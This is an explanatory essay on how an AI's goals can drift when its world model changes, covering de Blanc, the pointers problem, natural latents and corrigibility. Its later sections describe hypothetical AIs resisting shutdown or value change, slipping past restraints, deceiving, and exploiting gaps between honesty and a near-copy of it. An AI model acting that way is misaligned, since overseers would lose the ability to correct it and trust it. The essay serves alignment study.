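Both translations reproduce every prediction exactly, so both get a perfect score of 0 on de Blanc's measure, but they lead the agent to opposite acts. A compromise that made each direction half charged and half uncharged would score much worse, at about 5.5. It would also give everything a utility of 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either act. A program like de Blanc's would presumably find one of the two perfect translations, depending on its random starting values.

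The agent's past beliefs might help. If the agent was sure a minute ago that the box was charged, and the new model implies that the wheel was spinning left at that time, it could count spinning left as charged. But de Blanc's measure doesn't use such beliefs, and they wouldn't help if the agent had thought the two states equally likely.

Field discusses a similar mathematical case, which he takes from Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true. If another community had its own two symbols for these roots, there would be no fact about which symbol meant our *i*. Nothing mathematicians care about depends on the choice, but the agent with the box does care, and its new model gives it no way to choose.

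Exact ties like this are probably rare. Even if both ends of the corridor looked alike, the agent could still tell them apart by moving left or right. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for work on the problem and notes that it is also ad hoc, would take far too much computation for a large model, and doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change.

### Ghosts and trees

An AI that helps a person has to translate that person's goal into its own model of the world, which is probably better than theirs. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this is hard because people care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people. They also want these things to be a certain way, not just to look that way. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system cares whether the name is really there, although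 they may never find out.

But some of the things people infer don't exist. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to think that they are. If an AI pursuing this goal uses the person's model of the world, it may make bad predictions. If it uses a better model without ghosts, the goal has nothing to apply to. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions wouldn't always help either. Someone from before modern science would have no concept of genetic engineering, so it is unclear what their ranking of it would mean.

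Trees are easier because they are a pattern that recurs all over the earth, and you can learn something about the others by examining one. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a radically different model could notice this. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in one model correspond to anything in the world or in another model, what they correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

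"Ghost" seems to have no candidates at all, whereas "mass" had too many. De Blanc's method can't represent the absence of a candidate. The probabilities in φ always add up to 1, so every new state receives some mixture of the old utilities, even if the old model was mostly about ghosts. A bad total score might serve as a warning, but the method doesn't specify how bad the score must be before the agent should give up on the goal.

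One reviewer of Wentworth's post noticed the similarity to de Blanc's problem and objected that the post treats a person as having a fixed model, when people are always learning. The objection has some merit, since someone who learns that whales are not fish doesn't have to work out again whether they care about whales. But as the reviewer acknowledges, we would still need to explain how a person's goal can apply in every model they might come to accept.

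### Two kinds of novelty

Most discoveries are more like learning about whales than like losing phlogiston. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), tsvibt sorts these discoveries by how they relate to what is already in the mind. *Endosystemic* novelty fits in beside existing elements much as those elements fit with each other, as a new word does in a language. *Diasystemic* novelty consists of many coordinated changes to existing elements, or changes to a few that shape much of what the mind does. Examples are a change in grammar and the switch from describing equations in sentences ("the desired quantity, when squared…") to writing them in symbols.

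The distinction doesn't depend on how well someone can describe what they have learned. A person's way of unlocking their own front door fits neatly beside their other skills, though they probably couldn't explain it. But tsvibt thinks diasystemic novelty tends to be harder to put into words, perhaps because it is spread widely.

The same discovery may be a simple addition for one mind and a deeper change for another. Kuhn observes that astronomers could just add X-rays to what they knew, while for physicists who studied radiation, such as Kelvin, X-rays overturned an established way of thinking. Giving up phlogiston was probably similar. Chemists had used it to explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and how some acids form, so they had a lot to rethink, while the householder only had to describe some firewood differently.

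tsvibt even doubts that quantum mechanics is diasystemic for most people who learn it. They keep their everyday sense of how objects behave, along with Newton's mechanics, and use each theory where it works. De Blanc's agent could perhaps do the same, and go on using classical physics to decide what counts as the right temperature. This seems a sensible way to heat a room. It would be less use in a case where the two theories disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded.

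### How an unchanged part comes to do something else

Diasystemic novelty can change the effects of elements that it leaves exactly as they were. A short program shows how.

```
choose_route(routes):
    return the route with the lowest cost(route)

cost(route):
    return minutes(route)
```

Suppose one route to the shop takes 8 minutes and crosses three roads, while another takes 12 minutes and crosses none. The program picks the first route because 8 is less than 12. A programmer then rewrites the second function so that it returns the number of minutes plus 10 for every road crossed. It now returns 38 for the first route and still returns 12 for the second, so the program picks the second route. The code of *choose_route* has not changed.

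If twenty other functions call *cost*, the rewrite may change what all of them do. Adding a function that lists the shops along a route wouldn't change any of them until something called it. Functions depend on their surroundings less than holism implies, because any function that doesn't rely on *cost*, even indirectly, works as before.

The effects of *choose_route* also depend on what calls it. A council might use it to decide where to send walkers, and later to decide which path to close for repairs. The function would return the same path both times, but the first use would send people to that path and the second would keep them off it.

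A statement of a goal can be in the same position as *choose_route*. The earlier agent with complete power over a valley gives a lake 12, a forest 9 and a car park 1, and another part of the agent has to decide what counts as a lake. After learning a great deal about water, the agent might revise that part to group bodies of water by how much they hold and how they drain, so that an underground reservoir now counts as a lake. If a reservoir is easier to build, the agent may dig one and pave over the top, and an outsider who checked the three numbers would find them unchanged.

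## What would keep a mind's direction the same through new understanding?

The valley agent's three numbers stayed the same while its idea of a lake changed, so protecting the numbers would not have saved the lake. For a mind's direction to stay the same through new understanding, something other than these numbers has to last.

A formula that tsvibt adapted from Eisenstat gives part of the answer. The element and its way of steering must both be "R-stable", meaning stable under ontological revolutions, although what it steers may be replaced. This is hard to apply because the formula doesn't settle which description of the steering to use. The valley agent's score of 12 still makes it build whatever it counts as a lake, so under that description the relationship lasted. But the score no longer makes it build open water, which is what the outsider cared about.

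The element must also survive the changes a mind makes to itself. A mind with goals for the future has a reason to protect them. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, imagines a man halfway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because he would stop campaigning. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not a certainty, since people often welcome the way their desires change with age. The tendency also protects goals only against changes that the mind recognises as changes to its goals. The valley agent, for example, would have seen the new idea of a lake only as an improvement to its hydrology.

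A mind's other elements must also not gradually weaken the ones that set its direction. Suppose someone resolves never to lie but badly wants a promotion. They may keep finding misleading things to say that don't quite count as lies, until the resolution rules out very little.

Finally, an observer has to know all this beforehand, because it may be too late to intervene once the mind has changed. Observers can sometimes know such things in advance. For example, someone who can't guess whether a good reasoner will expect rain tomorrow can still expect its probabilities for rain and no rain to add up to about 1. But even this prediction depends on many parts of the mind still working as they do now, and the mind might rebuild any of them.

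### Leaving it to the world

The agent's goal changed because what it counted as a lake depended on its theory of lakes. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what many words refer to doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Putnam held that "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the samples that people call water. *Putnam on Natural-Kind Terms* explains that he took such words to be *rigid designators*, Kripke's name for terms that pick out the same thing in every possible world where it exists. People pass the word "water" on, and later speakers can use it to refer to the same liquid even if their beliefs about it are quite different.

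On this account, someone who thought water was an element and someone who thinks it is H₂O are talking about the same thing. Kuukkanen points out that this would let us compare old and new scientific theories, because a hidden essence shared by the samples determines what both theories are about. A goal might work the same way. The outsider could point to a few lakes and ask the agent for another thing of that kind.

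The main objection is that each sample belongs to many kinds. A lake is also a body of water, a habitat for fish and a store of drinking water. An underground reservoir is a body of water and a store of drinking water, but not much of a habitat. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the person pointing must single out the thing *as* a lake. More samples help if they rule out some of the kinds, but the outsider would have to know which kinds needed ruling out, including those nobody had thought of yet.

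The usual solution is to say that whoever introduces the word must have a rough description in mind, such as "this liquid". That works fairly well for water, but descriptions are made of concepts that the mind may later revise. Putnam also allowed that what counts as a natural kind depends partly on people's interests. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this removes any guarantee that a scientific term will keep its reference when beliefs change. Raatikainen is more hopeful in *Natural Kind Terms Again*. Some critics say that the account requires every natural kind to have a hidden microscopic essence, and he replies that they treat several separate questions as one.

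Even if the qua problem had a solution, fixed reference would not be enough to direct what the agent does. Suppose the agent's word "lake" still refers to lakes after it has learned more hydrology. Its belief that the reservoir is a lake would then be false, but it would dig the reservoir anyway. With fixed reference, the agent can be mistaken about its goal, but this affects its actions only if it looks for such mistakes and corrects them.

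### Concepts that different minds would share

According to David Lewis, a word means the most natural of the things that fit how people use it, so "plus" means addition and not quaddition. This could help a mind keep its meanings when its theories change, if the same property remains the best candidate. But Lewis gave no practical test for finding the natural properties in a set of data.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, come closer to giving one. Their subject is *latent variables*, the things a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Imagine a gauge at each end of a lake. The lake is equally likely to be 2 or 3 metres deep, and ripples change each gauge's reading by up to 10 centimetres, independently of the other. The depth is a latent variable that explains why the readings tend to agree. It meets two conditions:

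- *Mediation.* Once you know the depth, one reading tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy.* Either reading is enough to work out the depth. For example, a reading of 2.93 can only mean that the lake is 3 metres deep.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the readings and Λ is the depth, the conditions are

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ) and Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are rules for working out the depth from each reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once you know it, the details of one chunk tell you almost nothing about those of a distant one.

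Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gauges but explain them differently. Alice's model includes depth, while Bob's has some other latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, it determines the depth. Suppose one value of Bob's variable left the depth equally likely to be 2 or 3 metres. A reading of 2.93 on the first gauge would then raise the probability of a reading near 3 on the second from 50% to 100%. The readings would still carry information about each other even when the value of Bob's variable was known, so his variable would not meet the condition. Each value must therefore correspond to a single depth, which means Bob's variable can be translated into Alice's.

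They also prove that only natural latents guarantee this. Bob could use the first gauge's reading as his variable, because once you know that reading, you can learn nothing more about the second gauge from the first. Alice's variable is then translatable only if Bob can work it out from the first gauge alone. The same argument applies to the second gauge, so her variable must meet the redundancy condition.

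If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer. On average, it leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. Knowing the coin's bias would therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

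An agent that wanted the lake to be 3 metres deep could therefore keep its goal through a complete change of theory, as long as the conditions held. But the conditions are demanding. The old and new theories must make the same predictions about the readings, divide the readings up in the same way and fully explain what the readings have in common. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. A mind that has learned something important also usually makes different predictions afterwards.

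*Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows that a small difference between two minds' beliefs can give them very different natural latents. In its example, a channel carries a message of a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output is an exact copy of the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or one in a thousand million million. For Alice, the message itself is nearly a natural latent, and it contains a million bits. For Bob, the natural latent is empty because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Yet about 50 bits of evidence, as much as the results of 50 coin flips, would persuade either of them of the other's view.

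The developers found a partial fix. If both agents construct their latents by a particular method, they approximately agree about what each value of a latent implies for the data. But the general guarantee is weak, and weakens further as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubted that the original result was a flaw at all. A single experiment may decide between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read about it should reorganise their concepts. That seems right as a description of good reasoning, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants a goal to last, because such discoveries are the most likely to disturb it.

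Eisenstat has a related theory, which *Condensation* explains by imagining an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook relevant to any of them. Suppose a question about fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own, a question about animal populations needs 25, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations. If each topic's notebook includes those 20 pages, the clerk must fetch 95 pages for a visitor who asks both questions. Putting the shared pages in a separate notebook reduces this to 75. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same answers must contain approximately matching notebooks. Applied to minds, this means that two people who organise what they know this efficiently will have concepts that translate into each other.

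*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* treats condensation and natural latents as attempts to find out when different agents will use the same concepts. Condensation, Eisenstat's theory, also has limits. Information can't always be organised perfectly, and the theory ignores how long it takes to work out an answer from it. Two agents' ways of organising information also match only if they are for answering the same questions, and a mind that learns something new often starts to ask new ones.

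The strongest objection to relying on shared concepts is that people want many things that are harder to define than the depth of a lake. Byrnes says he doesn't know of any concept that would stay well defined in every future a powerful AI could bring about, be safe for that AI to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful for protecting society against other AIs. "Temperature" may well stay well defined, but an AI that cared only about temperature would be useless and probably dangerous.

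### Rules for unclear goals

When a concept doesn't carry over by itself, the mind could have a rule for deciding what its goal now means. De Blanc's method is one such rule, but it can't choose between two equally good translations. *Ambition, Openness, and Radical Novelty* argues that a mind has no neutral default to fall back on, because ignoring new possibilities is a choice about what matters, and so is averaging over the ways a goal might apply to them.

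Suppose the valley agent can no longer build an ordinary lake, and must choose between a forest, worth 9, and an underground reservoir with a paved top. If the reservoir counts as a lake, it is worth 12, and if it counts as a car park, it is worth 1. If the agent gives the two readings equal weight, the reservoir is worth 6.5, so the agent plants the forest. If it gives the first reading a weight of 80%, the reservoir is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8, so it builds the reservoir. If it ignores anything that its old concepts didn't cover, it never considers the reservoir. The three original scores give no reason to prefer any of these rules.

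A more flexible mind might have a procedure for reflection, such as imagining the new case in detail and consulting its reactions. The essay expresses doubt that any procedure could handle everything a mind may meet in a world as complicated as ours. A procedure is also made of mental elements, so it has to last through new understanding too. For instance, if the rule is to do what people would approve of after careful thought, a change in what the mind counts as a person or as careful thought could change the result.

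People seem to keep something like the same direction as their understanding grows. According to Byrnes, a person who wonders whether some strange new way of life counts as "human flourishing" will look at it from several angles and notice whether it seems good. The concept appears to extend easily to new cases because the person keeps consulting the same underlying reactions. An AI that had learned the concept but lacked the reactions might extend it in ways that people would find obviously wrong. If Byrnes is right, human goals last partly because people's reactions stay the same while their concepts change.

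Some commenters thought that language models already apply human moral judgements to unfamiliar cases rather well, and that people are less reliable at this than Byrnes implies. One said that an ancient Egyptian would probably have a low opinion of modern morality because we don't worship Ra. Byrnes had anticipated the claim about language models in his original post. He argued that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so success with such cases may not show what would happen with truly new ones. In reply to one commenter, he agreed that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn to imitate people, but he expects later AIs to depend much less on imitation.

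### An observer who has the same element

An observer might also try to understand an element by having a copy of it. *Gemini modeling* (tsvibt, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. Today she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl. Then she sees green bananas on the counter, and fetches a bowl and the Cheerios. We can easily guess that she thought the cereal had run out, then inferred from the bananas that someone had been shopping. We work this out by entertaining the same beliefs and seeing what we would do, which tsvibt calls *gemini modeling*, after the twins. We can't model a tree this way, because nothing in our heads does what the tree's weight does in the tree.

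An observer with a true twin of an element can see what the element would lead to in situations nobody has described, but the twin needs similar surroundings. For example, a human gene can do at least part of what it does in a person when it is in a mouse embryo. A bacterium often can't use the same gene correctly, because many human genes contain stretches that have to be cut out, and bacteria aren't equipped to remove them.

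An observer's twin of the goal "build a lake" is in a similar position once the agent knows a lot of hydrology that the observer doesn't, even if the goal hasn't changed. Elements that are useful in the same way to many kinds of mind should be less affected by such differences in knowledge. For example, a proposition has much the same logical consequences for anyone who reasons well. A copied car engine, however, behaves like the original only if someone also reproduces its fuel supply and air flow.

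Gemini modelling is one way to meet the last requirement, that an observer can know the mind's direction. It does not keep that direction the same, and it works only while the observer can learn what the mind learns.

### Staying within limits

The observer's trouble begins when the mind learns things that people can't follow, so one might keep it from learning them. tsvibt calls understanding "hand-holdable" if people can easily make it safe for a mind to acquire and use. A mind's knowledge of an obscure species of grass usually qualifies, because it makes little difference to anything. So does its idea of a coffee cup, if it thinks about cups as we do. The chess program AlphaZero's understanding also qualifies, even though nobody fully understands its moves, because all it can do is play a certain kind of game.

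tsvibt points out that safety may not belong to single pieces of understanding. Each fact needed to make a nuclear weapon from junk in a garage could be harmless, while all of them together would be a disaster. The same ability can also become dangerous as it improves. Most people's grasp of how others think is fairly harmless, but a much better one would make manipulation far easier.

Limits also have a drawback, because people want powerful artificial minds to help with things people don't yet understand. A chess program can be useful within narrow limits, but it is hard to set such limits for scientific work, which keeps changing how scientists think about more and more things.

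### Staying correctable

Another approach is to make sure people can correct the mind's direction if it drifts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to shape the whole future without correction, with a *corrigible* one. A corrigible AI may have flawed motivations, but it follows instructions safely and doesn't resist being shut down or having its values changed. He thinks developers should aim for corrigibility, and that it depends on motivations about actions rather than long-term results.

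An honest person, in this sense, won't tell a lie now even if telling the truth will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that only aims for its next action to follow its instructions would not have the reason to resist being shut down that it would have if it wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime.

People will also want such an AI to pursue some long-term results, and these will often conflict with its restraints. Carlsmith considers two main ways this could go wrong. The AI could find a route that its restraints don't cover, as the valley agent did when it had to do without pumps, or the restraints could carry too little weight. Suppose an illegal plan is worth 100 to the AI and the best legal one is worth 60. A penalty of 50 for breaking the law brings the illegal plan down to 50, so the AI chooses the legal one. But if it then discovers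 an illegal plan worth 1,000, the same penalty leaves that plan at 950. An unlimited penalty might make the AI too cautious to be useful, because almost any action has some small chance of breaking a law. Carlsmith favours a limited penalty and accepts that it will be hard to get the balance right.

Restraints can also fail because the AI's concepts change. If its idea of lying depends on a picture of the world that it later gives up, the rule against lying may no longer apply to anything it does. Making the AI correctable reduces the number of concepts that have to survive ontological change, but doesn't remove the problem. People can correct an AI's mistaken idea of a lake as long as the AI still understands what correction is and still respects it.

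*Ambition, Openness, and Radical Novelty* goes further and conjectures that a very ambitious mind has to leave its goal open. If it meets something to which its values don't apply, it has to decide what it wants before it can get it. A mind that would be happy with one diamond can ignore the new thing, but a mind that wants to turn everything within reach into diamonds can't, so according to the essay, it will let outside influences, such as arguments, reshape its values. This may describe some people quite well, but it wouldn't by itself keep a mind's direction the same, because that direction would depend on whatever influences the mind. A correctable mind is a safer version of the same idea, in which only certain people have that influence.

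### How exact does it have to be?

Byrnes describes a choice between two dangers for an AI that learns its desires from rewards. If it never stops learning desires this way, they fit the reward more and more closely, including its flaws. An AI rewarded for people's approval might eventually kidnap their families to get it. If it stops early, it keeps the desires it has, but it must keep learning about the world to be useful, so the concepts in those desires keep changing. The valley agent was an extreme case of the second danger.

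Byrnes suspects that the human brain avoids both dangers with compassion. In his admittedly simplified theory, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are physically present. When they are absent, it stops revising what it has learned but still applies it. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even though they could often get away with it. Compassion would then be an example of a mental element that experience can shape without gradually destroying it.

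Carlsmith asks how close an AI's motivations must be to human ones. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. He argues that the second AI may still be safe, because it only needs to recognise and reject dishonest actions, not find the most honest action possible. Similarly, a program can reliably recognise cats in photographs even if its idea of a cat is odd enough that the most catlike image it could construct would look nothing like a cat. A rough idea of a lake can be enough for an AI that only has to recognise that it mustn't pave over the valley without asking, but not for one that has to design the best possible lake.

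This is a good argument for relaxing the requirements, but it is weaker if the AI has a reason to look for exceptions. Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about 1% of actions. An AI that considers one ordinary action will probably get it right. If it searches through 1,000 plans, it can expect to find about ten on which the two disagree, and if deceiving people would help it, it may prefer those plans. Carlsmith recognises this pressure, and part of his answer is to limit the AI's opportunities as well as its motives. He is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe. He thinks relying on strange motivations in an AI much more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous.

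Byrnes expects failures caused by shifting concepts to be fairly blatant in many cases, because he thinks ordinary ideas of what is good rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would clear up. He admits he has no crisp argument for this. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a detailed argument that a small change to a corrigible AI's motivations would probably make it seize power. His case for optimism rests largely on how well AI systems already behave in situations somewhat unlike their training, but a change in an AI's basic concepts could take it much further from its training.
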